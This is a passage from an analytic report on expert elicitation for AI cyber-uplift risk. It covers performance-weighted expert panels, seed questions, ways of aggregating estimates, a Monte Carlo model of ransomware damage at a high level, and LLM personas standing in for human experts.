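Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels on subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes and banking risks, with more than 67,000 individual assessments. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the panels, as measured by the product of calibration and information. A single expert got all the weight in 15 panels. Clients sometimes object to this, and Cooke and Goossens reply that a zero weight means the other experts had already supplied the same knowledge, not that the expert was worthless. The assessments of experts who received no weight also show how much the result would change if the best expert had been absent.

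One of the 45 panels was about information security. Its 13 experts answered 32 questions, 10 of which were seeds. The equally weighted combination was slightly better calibrated (0.80 against 0.71), but the performance-weighted one was 70% more informative, so its product of calibration and informativeness was higher (1.22 against 0.72). The best individual expert had a calibration score of only 0.31, so relying on one person would have been worse than using either combination.

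These results overstate how well performance weights do, because the analysts used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them. Clemen removed one seed at a time, calculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

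In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) argued that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Experts who got the missing seed wrong gain weight when it is removed, and experts who got it right lose weight, so the combination is at its worst on the question it has to predict. For example, one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the missing tail. Leaving out a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32% in the same way, so the combination does badly every time.

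Cooke instead took the 13 usable panels with at least 16 seeds, split each panel's seeds in half, set weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, 20 or more wins would happen about 0.5% of the time. Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the probability of 21 or more. The two comparisons from each panel involve the same experts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests.

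Results continued to conflict. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) also removed one seed at a time, from a larger set of panels. They found that performance weights were no longer clearly better than equal weights and questioned whether seeds were worth the effort. Their study has the same bias as Clemen's, and some of their figures also differed from those from the model's standard software.

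Colson and Cooke (2017) give the fullest reply in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, which covers 33 newer panels with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. On the seeds used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one panel, and the product of their statistical accuracy and informativeness scores was on average 3.4 times as high. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of the seeds and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Their average advantage shrank to a factor of about 1.4, and the factor ranged from less than 0.5 to 7.5 across panels.

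The advantage seems real but is much smaller than the first comparisons suggested, and it comes from narrower ranges. On the new questions, the performance-weighted combinations had about 75% of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones but twice the information. Multiplying these two figures gives 1.5, which is close to the average advantage. A company planning its security budget might prefer a range half as wide, but a regulator worried about a rare disaster might prefer the wider, better-calibrated one.

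The tests also had little power to detect poor calibration. In a panel with ten seeds, a 20% test set has two questions, too few to show much about whether a 90% range is right. In Cooke's older comparisons, which used at least eight test questions each, the performance-weighted combination was better calibrated than the equally weighted one in 13 cases, worse in 7 and equal in 6. This fits the idea that performance weights need a fair number of seeds to work well, though Colson and Cooke found no correlation between the number of seeds and the size of the advantage in the newer panels. The best predictor they found of that advantage was the best expert's calibration, since weights can't help much if nobody on the panel is good.

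### Whether experts really differ, and whether they answer honestly

Performance weights make sense only if some people are consistently better at these questions than others. Opponents of the weights argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, according to *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested whether the scores could be due to luck. For each of 44 panels, they simulated 1,000 panels of artificial experts by randomly mixing the real experts' answers. If the people in a panel were interchangeable, mixing their answers should have made no difference, but the real experts were significantly better calibrated than the artificial ones. This is evidence that experts differ in skill on a given set of seed questions, but it doesn't show whether the same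 people are better on the target questions, which may require different knowledge.

The evidence on single best estimates has changed. In 2008, Cooke wrote that earlier research had found no significant difference in how close the performance-weighted and equal-weighted medians came to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite a later analysis of 75 million test predictions in which the performance-weighted median was closer 74% of the time. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) put the improvement in prediction at 43% with performance weights and 29% with equal weights. These results matter for AI uplift because readers often take away only the single best estimate.

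Clemen also asked whether the scoring encourages experts to report their honest beliefs on every question. Cooke's model does so only over a long series of questions. With ten seeds, an expert could widen eight ranges until they almost certainly contained the truth and deliberately make the other two wrong, one too low and one too high. This could earn a good calibration score without much skill, although the wide ranges would lower the expert's information score somewhat. An honest expert has little reason to do this, but a panel member who works for an AI company may have a stake in the result.

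Scoring each answer separately would avoid this trick, but Cooke objects to the usual rule for doing so. In Cooke's example, two forecasters predict rain on 1,000 days, and each gives a 5% chance on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on exactly five of the 100 days given a 5% chance. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second gets the better score (0.835 against 0.665) despite giving badly wrong probabilities, which Cooke considers a flaw in the rule. However, the second forecaster perfectly separated wet days from dry ones, and many people would find that more useful than perfect calibration. The dispute is partly about what good judgment means, which an organiser should decide before anyone sees the scores.

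### Joining the weights to IDEA

Panels that use Cooke's model usually limit discussion to training and briefing, and most IDEA panels weight all experts equally. Hanea and colleagues propose combining the two methods by keeping IDEA's rounds and weighting the final answers by performance. IDEA allows this because it requires answers to be combined mathematically but doesn't specify how.

Experts who have talked to each other may no longer provide independent information. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined this with forecasts of geopolitical events and found that the loss of independence was modest and that gains in group accuracy made up for it. Discussion could still spoil the seed questions, because if one expert knows a good source for a question and tells the others, they will all score well. The organisers can avoid this by keeping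 the seed questions out of the discussion or by scoring only the answers that experts gave beforehand.

Only one year of the forecasting tournament used to test IDEA provided enough data to calculate Cooke's weights. Hanea and colleagues applied them to a group made up of the previous year's best performers. The weighted forecasts were slightly more accurate than the equally weighted ones, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers calculated the weights from the same questions they used for the comparison. Weights may also have little to improve in a group already selected for accuracy. Participants' confidence in the tournament was barely related to their accuracy or calibration, so an analyst can't use confidence as a shortcut for setting weights.

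Answers to the four-part IDEA question have to be converted to fit Cooke's model. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) rescaled each range from the Great Barrier Reef study to 90% confidence, then treated the lowest value as the 5th percentile, the best estimate as the 50th and the highest value as the 95th. Treating the best estimate as the 50th percentile would cause a problem for the cyber panels, because Murray and colleagues treat it as the most likely value, not the median. The two can differ greatly for a quantity such as the damage from an attack, where a few cases are enormous. Asking for the median directly would be better.

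Of the 58 reef participants, only 23 had calibration scores above 0.05. The highest score was 0.53, although 0.93 was possible with 13 questions, and the difference came entirely from one more true answer falling outside the ranges. Hemming and colleagues also note that an expert whose median is exactly right on nine of ten questions would get a very poor calibration score, because the rules count a true answer equal to the median as lying below it. They conclude that performance weights can improve an IDEA panel's results but may not, and that seeds are mainly useful for showing which combination represents the uncertainty best.

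### What weights could do for a cyber panel

None of the main studies of AI uplift appears to have used performance weights. Murray and colleagues used plain averages in the malware pilot, and the ransomware study and the worm survey also appear to have had no seed questions. The method has been applied to cybersecurity before. Examples include the panel in Cooke and Goossens's collection and a 2012 paper on quantifying information security risks, which Cooke (2022) lists in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*.

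Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions could have changed the pilot's results a great deal. For a model that can solve the hardest task, Frog WAF, the plain average of the five final answers was 58%. Giving all the weight to Group A would have raised the estimate to 72%, and giving it all to Group B would have lowered it to 38%. Seed questions can help choose between the groups only if they test what the groups disagreed about, which was whether success on hard competition tasks carries over to real malware development.

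According to Hemming and colleagues, a good seed question should draw on the same knowledge as the target questions, take a similar form, and be neither easy to guess nor so hard that experts can't form a reasonable judgment. Predictions are better than questions about the past. General-knowledge questions are no substitute, because performance on them does not predict performance in the expert's own field, according to research cited by Cooke and Goossens.

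Two of the panels that Cooke and Goossens describe show problems with seed questions. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers fluctuated, so the seeds did not test what the experts knew. In another study, financial experts predicted the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. They scored very well, but no better than a simple rule based on past prices. A cyber panel should therefore compare its experts with a simple rule, such as repeating last year's figure or extending the trend in benchmark scores.

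### Candidate seeds

Unpublished benchmark results would be the easiest seeds to get, because AI companies and government institutes test models before release and could hold back a few scores for a panel. *Scalable Delphi* uses held-out benchmark scores in a similar way to test panels made up of language models. But these seeds would test only whether an expert knows what models can do. Groups A and B could have predicted the same scores and still disagreed about what the scores mean for criminals. Leakage is also likely. The pilot's panel included someone from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, and if the tasks are public, any expert can run them. These seeds also age quickly, because anyone can guess the next score once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark.

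The most relevant seed questions would come from uplift trials that have finished but not yet been published, because their results bear directly on the disagreement between the pilot's groups. In the four months between the end of RAND's trial and its publication, the organisers could have asked a panel to predict the success rate on each challenge, with and without AI. Few people know such results, but some of them would also be suitable panel members, so organisers would have to ask each expert whether they were involved in the trial.

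Seed questions based on trial results can become less useful as AI improves. A question about a specific chatbot from 2025 still has a correct answer after better models appear, but the skill it tests may be less relevant if the target questions concern agents that carry out attacks on their own. An expert who correctly judged how much a chatbot would help novices may have no special insight into what novices can do with an agent. There are also few trials, and questions drawn from the same trial are not independent, because an expert who misjudges the participants' skill could get all of them wrong.

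Seed questions based on incident and insurance statistics would test different knowledge. Research Outreach, a publisher of science articles, says that seeds often come from official reports that are not yet public, and police forces and insurers produce similar reports on cybercrime. Their figures are relevant to the number of attacks, the share of victims who pay and the cost of each incident. They provide little information about AI's contribution because, as Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper, few data on realised harm can be linked directly to AI.

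When seed questions come from an insurer's forthcoming claims report, the answers are fairly safe from leakage if the publisher cooperates. The bigger danger is that experts can work out most of the answer from last year's report, in which case the seed mainly tests whether they looked it up. New editions appear regularly, so fresh seeds are easy to find, but insurers may change what they cover or how they count claims. The question then needs to state the new report's definitions, or experts will lose points for not knowing about the change.

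Short-term forecasts are best protected against leakage because the answers don't exist yet. An analyst might ask how many victims ransomware gangs will name on their websites in the next three months, or whether a new model will solve a particular task by a certain date. The first question is more useful because Cooke's model works best with quantities that can take a range of values. Forecasts also test whether experts can judge a changing situation, which is close to what the target questions require. But their relevance depends on the subject, and a forecast of the number of victims tests knowledge of AI uplift no better than a question about last year's statistics does.

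If a panel waits three months for forecasts to resolve, new models might be out before the weights are ready. The panel could publish an equally weighted result at once and add the weighted one later. Readers would then see how much the weights changed the result, and nobody could accuse the analyst of choosing the method after seeing which answer it gave.

### Three sample seed questions

The figures below are invented. For each question, experts would give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

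1. **Uplift trial:** Sixty professional programmers with no security training each had eight hours to break into a test web server. Thirty could use Model M as it was on 1 March, and the other thirty could use any tool except AI. Of those without AI, 20% succeeded. What percentage of those with Model M succeeded?
2. **Unpublished benchmark result:** An evaluator ran Model M 20 times on each of 30 unpublished hacking-competition tasks, with access to a command line and no human help. The fastest human team had taken between one and four hours on each task. On what percentage of the tasks did the model succeed in at least 19 of its 20 attempts?
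3. **Insurance statistic:** From January to June, an insurer received 240 ransomware claims from companies with annual revenue above $100 million. The policyholder or the insurer had paid a ransom in 30% of such claims in the previous six months. In what percentage of the new claims did either of them pay?

Like the malware question, the trial question gives a baseline and asks for the success rate with AI, so it is the closest test of the experts' judgment of uplift. The benchmark question tests whether they understand what "reliably solves" means for a real model, a phrase that caused confusion in the pilot. The insurance question would be useful for the part of a ransomware model that covers payments, but an expert could answer it well without knowing anything about AI.

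A panel would need at least ten such questions, preferably from several unrelated sources. This would add little to the experts' workload. Three percentiles for each of ten seeds make 30 numbers, while each member of the ransomware panel gave 400. Finding good seeds takes more effort. Cooke and Goossens say that most of the studies in their collection needed one to three months of work in total, and that doing without seeds would have saved some of it.

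Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights if the equally weighted combination is acceptably calibrated. An analyst with nine experts and ten seeds might be wise to use the seeds to check this calibration first, and switch to performance weights only if it is unacceptable. The analyst should also remove each seed and each expert in turn to see how much the result changes. In a real estate study, one of five experts had all the weight, and removing that person changed the combined estimates about as much as the largest disagreement between any expert and the equally weighted average. A cyber panel's result would be hard to defend to a regulator if it depended that much on one person.

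### Practice exercises and superforecasters' records

Cyber panels have so far used other ways to guard against poor judgment. The calibration exercises in Murray and colleagues' method can teach experts what a 90% range means and show them whether their own ranges are too narrow. Panels that use Cooke's model often begin similarly, with about five practice seeds. But practice answers do not affect the weights, so if a panel uses only practice exercises, an expert who remains overconfident has as much influence as anyone else. If the exercises use general-knowledge questions, good results are also little evidence that an expert judges cyberattacks well. The exercises would be more useful if organisers wrote them about cybersecurity and kept the scores.

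The evidence for superforecasters is stronger because they have already done well on many questions with known outcomes. In the tournament that Hanea and colleagues studied, groups made up of the previous year's best forecasters outperformed the other groups in every year that included such groups, although the difference was not significant in the year with detailed results. Colson and Cooke compare selecting superforecasters to performance weighting, since the tournament's winning team in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants.

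Accurate forecasts of world events are good evidence that someone can handle probabilities and update on news, but weaker evidence that they can judge how hard it is to develop an exploit. In the worm survey, the superforecasters rated criminal groups as far more capable of developing the necessary exploit than the experts did. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their view seriously, but the experts know more about exploits, and nobody had scored either group on questions of this kind. Asking both groups the same cybersecurity seed questions would show whether forecasting skill makes up for a lack of technical knowledge.

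## Combining the experts' estimates, and the ransomware study

After a panel gives its final answers, the analyst needs a rule for combining them. The choice of rule hardly matters when the experts agree, but it can change the result a great deal when they split into camps. It also matters when the analyst multiplies the answers to several questions, because small differences grow with each multiplication.

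### One question, five answers

On Frog WAF, the hardest task in the malware pilot, the five final answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. The table shows the results of combining them under three common rules, and what the results would have been if one of the experts who answered 70% had answered 38%.

| Rule | Result | With one 70% changed to 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58% | 52% |
| Median | 70% | 38% |
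| Average in log-odds | 59% | 52% |

The mean is the chance of success you would get by picking one of the five experts at random and believing them. It suits an analyst who has no reason to trust one expert more than another, but it gives a mistaken answer as much weight as a considered one.

The median suits a panel where most people are roughly right and the outliers are probably slips. Murray and colleagues use it to summarise the first round of their panels, before anyone has had a chance to correct slips. In the pilot, however, the low answers were a considered minority view. The median of 70% does not reflect that view, and it would have moved by 32 points if one expert had changed their mind.

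To average in log-odds, the analyst converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), takes the mean and converts back. The five answers become 0.85, 0.85, 1.10, −0.49 and −0.49, with a mean of 0.36, which converts to 59%. On this scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is as big a step as going from 50% to 9%, so using this method means assuming that an expert who says 0.1% rather than 1% knows something important. Choosing log-odds over the plain mean makes little difference in the pilot, where no answer was extreme, but it matters for rare events. If two experts put the chance of an attack at 1% and 0.01%, the plain mean is 0.5% and the log-odds average is 0.1%. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the log-odds average 0%, whatever the other experts say.

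For the pilot's published curve, Murray and colleagues also used a Bayesian method that gives less weight to points where the experts disagree. This keeps noisy points from distorting the curve. But the panel disagreed most about the hardest tasks, so the answers most informative about future models had the least influence.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

Both the mean and the log-odds average fall in a gap where nobody on the panel had answered. A mixture of distributions avoids hiding this. Each expert's answer becomes a probability distribution, and the analyst gives each distribution an equal share of the total:

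f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)] / n

The pilot did not collect ranges, so suppose that each of the three people in Group A had given a 90% range of 60% to 80%, and each of the two in Group B a range of 30% to 46%. Averaging the limits gives a panel range of 48% to 66%. This suggests moderate confidence in about 57%, but it excludes every panelist's best guess. The mixture has a larger peak around 70% and a smaller one around 38%, and its 90% range runs from about 32% to 78%.

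The mean of the mixture is still about 57%, so an analyst who needs one number can use that. The two humps also show that the experts have an unresolved disagreement, and the analyst can commission a test that might settle it. Performance weights would use the same formula with different shares for the experts.

### From ranges to a total

When the result depends on several risk factors, multiplying everyone's best guesses is not enough. According to Murray and colleagues, people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, or mode. The product of several modes is generally not the mode, the median or the mean of the total. In the ransomware study, they therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which builds up the distribution of the total from random draws:

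1. For every expert, risk factor and level of AI capability, fit a distribution to the expert's best guess and range.
2. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
3. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
4. Multiply the values to get the annual damage.
5. Repeat many times and collect the results.

For probabilities, they fit a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can skew in either direction. Its two parameters, α and β, give a mean of α/(α + β) and, when both are above 1, a mode of (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). With α = 3 and β = 12.33, for example, the mode is 15% and the mean is almost 20%, because the distribution has a longer tail above the mode than below it. About 90% of the distribution lies between 6% and 38%.

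For numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, they fit a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If the mode is m, the mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. The fitting program keeps m at the expert's best guess and adjusts a and b until the distribution matches the expert's range.

An invented example shows how much the tails matter. Suppose an expert's best guesses are that AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2 and damage by 1.1, and raises the chance of success from 10% to 15%. The expert is sure about attempts and damage but thinks the number of attackers could be anywhere from unchanged to eight times as high. The chance of success follows the beta distribution above.

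| Factor | Increase using best guesses | Increase using means |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 1.5 | 1.96 |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | About 3 | About 6.5 |

The expected damage is more than twice the figure based on the best guesses, although the expert has not changed any of those guesses. Most of the difference comes from the unlikely case of a huge influx of attackers, so the expected damage is only as reliable as the expert's judgment of that case.

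It also matters that all the factors are drawn from the same expert. If one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes nothing, their totals are 16 and 1, with a mean of 8.5. If the program picked an expert separately for each factor, it would mostly produce combinations that neither expert believes, and the mean would drop to 5.1. Mixing answers can also make the mean too high. If one expert expects four times as many attackers and the other expects four times the damage, both estimate a total of 4, but mixing their answers gives a mean of 6.25.

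The simulation doesn't account for the way one expert's errors on different factors can be related. An expert who is unsure whether competition puzzles reveal anything about real attacks will probably estimate every factor too high or every factor too low. Because the simulation draws each factor separately, many of these errors cancel out, and the resulting range is too narrow. Murray and colleagues mention statistical methods for linking the draws, but left them out to keep the model simple.

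### The attack and its baseline

In the human panel's scenario, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million rents ransomware from a larger criminal group. The gang breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched flaw in software that faces the internet. It then copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands payment, threatening to publish the data.

The baseline is also built from estimates. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 individuals and gangs that rent ransomware and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of this size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of that group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs. They settled on 200 attempts per gang per year, having estimated 150 from staff time, 350 from known victims and 400 from how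 often a gang needs to be paid.

An attack has to pass nine steps that can fail, and multiplying their probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The baseline damage is therefore:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Long tails also raise the estimates here, even before AI is considered. The estimated range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40. With those figures as firm limits, the PERT formula gives a mean of 13.5 gangs instead of 10. Doing the same for attempts and damage raises the total from $102 million to about $182 million.

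As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated what all ransomware gangs would earn if everyone in the business earned as much as the people in these ten. They got about $600 million, not far from the $813 million in ransoms that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported for 2024. This supports the estimate of the overall scale of ransoms. But the check would give the same result with twice as many attempts and half the success rate, and it doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the damage.

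### What the panel had to estimate

The nine experts estimated ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability. BountyBench tasks marked the levels for five of the factors, and Cybench tasks marked them for the other five.

Some of these pairings were weak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations. They chose Cybench because it includes cryptography, and the quality of the encryption might affect the attackers' bargaining position. The experts therefore had to use an AI's skill at cryptography puzzles to estimate how well it would negotiate a ransom.

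The five-level scale is also coarse. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve roughly the 20 easiest of Cybench's 42 tasks. The panel had considered the 11th and 24th tasks but none in between, so its estimates for current AI use the 11th. On BountyBench, the best agent had solved five tasks scattered across the difficulty ranking, and the researchers treated this as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest. They then used the panel's answers for a task that is 13th according to the report's text but 16th in its ranking. The panel's figures for "current" AI therefore correspond only loosely to any real system.

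The table gives the baseline for each factor, with its 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets, and the main arguments from the workshop.

| Risk factor | Baseline | Why AI might help a lot | Why it might help little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | Newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code | Entry takes money and a reputation; one group, LockBit, wanted a deposit of one bitcoin |
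| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | Finding flaws and writing exploits take the most time, and AI speeds up both | More attacks attract more attention |
| Getting in | 60% (25% to 90%) | The harder test tasks involve the kind of flaw that lets attackers in | The easier tasks show hardly any useful skill |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20% to 90%) | Weaker gangs would catch up | Established gangs already know how |
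| Gaining higher privileges | 70% (25% to 90%) | Most small firms have badly configured defences | Success depends on the victim's set-up |
| Spreading through the network | 65% (50% to 80%) | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% (60% to 90%) | A gang that got this far with such an AI would rarely fail | Good backups still protect the victim |
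| Getting the victim to pay | 30% (15% to 50%) | AI could find damaging files and write persuasive threats | Company policy often decides the matter |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $165,000 ($50,000 to $400,000) | Gangs could find crueller threats, such as harming hospital patients | Gangs already ask for what the firm can afford |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000 to $1.5 million) | The attack would reach more systems | Gangs with high privileges already reach most of a small firm's systems |

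Many of the arguments for little uplift rest on factors unrelated to AI, such as an attacker's criminal reputation or a victim's policy on ransoms. A better model doesn't change these factors, so no benchmark score could settle the arguments.

The probability that victims would pay was among the most disputed. Some experts argued that older models' abilities had tended to improve together, so a model that was good at coding was probably good at negotiation too. But newer models get more of their skill from reinforcement learning on technical tasks, and may improve at coding without becoming much better writers. If so, hacking benchmarks have become a worse guide to the non-technical parts of an attack.

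Another argument pointed to a weakness in the model. AI might help the weaker gangs most, which would raise the average gang's success rate, but those gangs may also carry out fewer attacks. If weaker gangs made a fifth of all attempts and doubled their success rate, the overall rate would rise by at most a fifth, even if they made up most of the gangs. The model multiplies an average number of attempts by an average success rate, so its result is right only if experts weight each gang's success rate by how often it attacks.

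### How far the experts agreed

The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities. Disagreement about these quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues think some of this reflects real uncertainty about what very capable AI would mean for crime, but they point out that it may also arise because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, while estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs have no upper limit.

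The pilot supports the arithmetic explanation. Its question was also about a probability, but the low baseline left plenty of room for disagreement, and the two groups' estimates moved further apart as the tasks got harder. Similar disagreements may have existed on the ransomware panel without appearing in its estimates. Since estimates of quantities vary so much more than estimates of probabilities, a panel short of time might do better to discuss the number of gangs than another step of the attack.

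Murray and colleagues also examined whether experts were less certain of their answers when those answers were unusual. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's mean. A correlation near 1 means that the expert gave wider ranges when further from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so this pattern was strong for some experts and almost absent for others.

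This correlation measures agreement rather than accuracy, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, since the whole group may be far from the truth. A confident expert who was the only one to be right would score poorly. Experts also chose their own confidence levels, so a wide range may mean only that the expert chose a high one. And if the calculation pooled dollars with probabilities, the difference in units would itself produce some correlation, because damage estimates have both wider ranges and larger distances from the mean. Seed questions would be a better way to identify overconfident experts.

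The simulation also includes mistaken answers. Each expert supplies a ninth of the draws, including the one whose estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline. An error on the low side does limited harm, but one on the high side can raise the mean a lot. If eight experts say that AI doubles the number of gangs, a ninth who mistakenly says it cuts the number to a third lowers the mean multiplier from 2 to 1.8, while a ninth who mistakenly says 20 times raises it to 4.

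The human panel's distribution of total damage had a long upper tail, which got heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. The mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulation's draws. That could happen if most experts expected a modest increase and one or two expected an enormous one, or if several experts gave ranges with very high upper limits. The difference matters because a single expert's view is easy to question in another discussion. Running the simulation nine more times, leaving out a different expert each time, would show which case it was.

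### Testing the model of the attack

Even perfect estimates would give the wrong total if the model misrepresented how attacks work. In the ransomware model, an attack causes damage only if every step succeeds. But a gang that has stolen a firm's data can demand money without encrypting anything, as the well-known group Cl0p increasingly does.

Suppose either theft or encryption were enough for an attack to succeed. In the baseline, encryption works 80% of the time, and collecting the data and getting it out works 76.5% of the time. If the two are independent, both succeed 61% of the time, and at least one succeeds 95% of the time. The overall success rate would then be about 10% instead of 6.4%. AI would also matter less at each of these steps. Raising the success of encryption from 80% to 90% makes the whole attack 1.125 times as likely to succeed if every step is necessary, but only about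 1.025 times as likely if either theft or encryption is enough.

The model also treats each step as a complete success or a complete failure. The expert who reviewed the baseline said that a gang which gets about 60% of the data it wanted often has enough for extortion. Failed attempts also usually cost the victim money, but the model counts them as harmless. About 1,870 of the baseline's 2,000 attempts a year fail. If investigating each failure cost the firm $20,000, the baseline damage would be $37 million higher.

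In the model, defenders do not respond to AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. That is reasonable for a forecast of a few months, but less so for the most capable AI they consider, which a given firm's attackers may not have for years, or which its security supplier may already be using. Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment across firms of all sizes fell from $2 million to $1 million in a year. A drop that large could easily hide an increase in the number of attacks from anyone checking the panel's estimates against total losses.

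Finally, every gang in the model has full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of access once safeguards become harder to defeat. Even with that factor, the estimate may be too high, because the gangs with the most to gain from AI could be the least able to get past the safeguards.

### Rare, very costly attacks

The damage from one attack is especially hard to estimate because a few attacks cost far more than the rest. For firms of the size in this scenario, Sophos reported a median ransom demand of $330,000 and a mean of $1.7 million. Murray and colleagues used the ratio of these figures to convert a later average payment of $106,000 into an assumed mean of $550,000. An expert who pictures a typical case could therefore give a figure five times lower than an expert who holds the same beliefs but pictures the mean.

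People who estimate an average by intuition can easily leave out rare, very expensive attacks, and the panel's ranges don't correct for this. Murray and colleagues asked experts how uncertain they were about the average, not how much individual attacks vary. An expert who has seen many ordinary cases might be confident that the average recovery cost is between $600,000 and $700,000. But if one attack in 200 spread to the victim's customers and cost $100 million, that alone would add $500,000 to the average.

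The choice of distribution makes extreme losses even harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues chose beta and PERT distributions partly because their limits rule out impossible values, but a PERT distribution also rules out any damage above its fitted maximum. The long tail in the panel's results therefore comes from experts' uncertainty about averages and their disagreements, not from a separate estimate of disasters. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds some amount, such as $1 billion a year. The simulation can estimate that chance by counting the draws above that amount, but if the amount is high enough, the result depends almost entirely on the experts' upper limits.

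## Language models as panel members

The human ransomware panel took eight weeks and covered one of the nine attack scenarios. It took invitations to 43 experts to fill the panel's nine places, and covering the other eight scenarios in the same way would have meant filling 72 more. Murray and colleagues also wanted estimates at ten levels of AI capability, but the human experts had time for only five. Nine scenarios, with about ten risk factors each and ten capability levels, require about 900 questions, or 4,500 answers if five people answer each one.

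An LLM panel consists of several instances of a language model that are given different expert personas and answer in place of human experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz put the ransomware questions to a panel built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The panel took 11 minutes and cost $11.

### How a simulated panel works

Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the estimator. For each question, their program takes it through these steps:

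1. It receives a persona, the attack scenario and the baseline for the risk factor.
2. It breaks the benchmark task into the steps needed to solve it and judges how hard they are. Benchmark descriptions are sometimes only a sentence long, so without this step the estimator might not understand what solving the task involves.
3. It makes a first estimate, then considers what its range would mean in practice.
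4. It gives a final estimate, a range and its reasons.

The five personas all work in cybersecurity and include a malware analyst from an anti-virus laboratory, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The profiles are detailed to encourage varied answers, and each specifies a bias. For example, the malware analyst stresses how complex an attack is to program, and the compliance officer stresses how well security controls work. None of the five is a professional attacker, so the profiles themselves seem to favor low estimates of uplift.

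The estimators answered only once, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early tests. One cybersecurity expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

Lorenz and Fritz kept more of the Delphi procedure. They adapted the same personas and ran them on GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. After the first round, another instance of the model, acting as mediator, summarized the estimates and arguments anonymously without recommending a value. The panelists then revised their answers, and the final estimate was the average. Fritz also co-authored the nine-scenario report, so the two projects are not fully independent.

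### The ransomware attack, estimated twice

Murray and colleagues have both human and LLM estimates only for the small-firm ransomware scenario. The LLM panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds because both panels started from the same baselines, many of which were already high. If human experts raised a baseline from 70% to 76%, a program that repeated the baseline would be only 8% below their estimate. The comparison would show that the LLM panel added something only if its answers were closer to the human ones than the baselines were.

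The LLM panel's estimates of the numbers of gangs, attempts and dollars were up to 70% lower than the human panel's. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 9% of the human figure. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the LLM panel's. The long upper tails in the human answers probably widened the gap further, because they raise the mean.

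The comparison for current AI may understate the difference between the human and LLM estimates. Murray and colleagues represented current AI by the 11th-easiest Cybench task when they used human estimates and by the 19th-easiest when they used LLM estimates, so the LLM panel gave lower figures for an AI assumed to be more capable.

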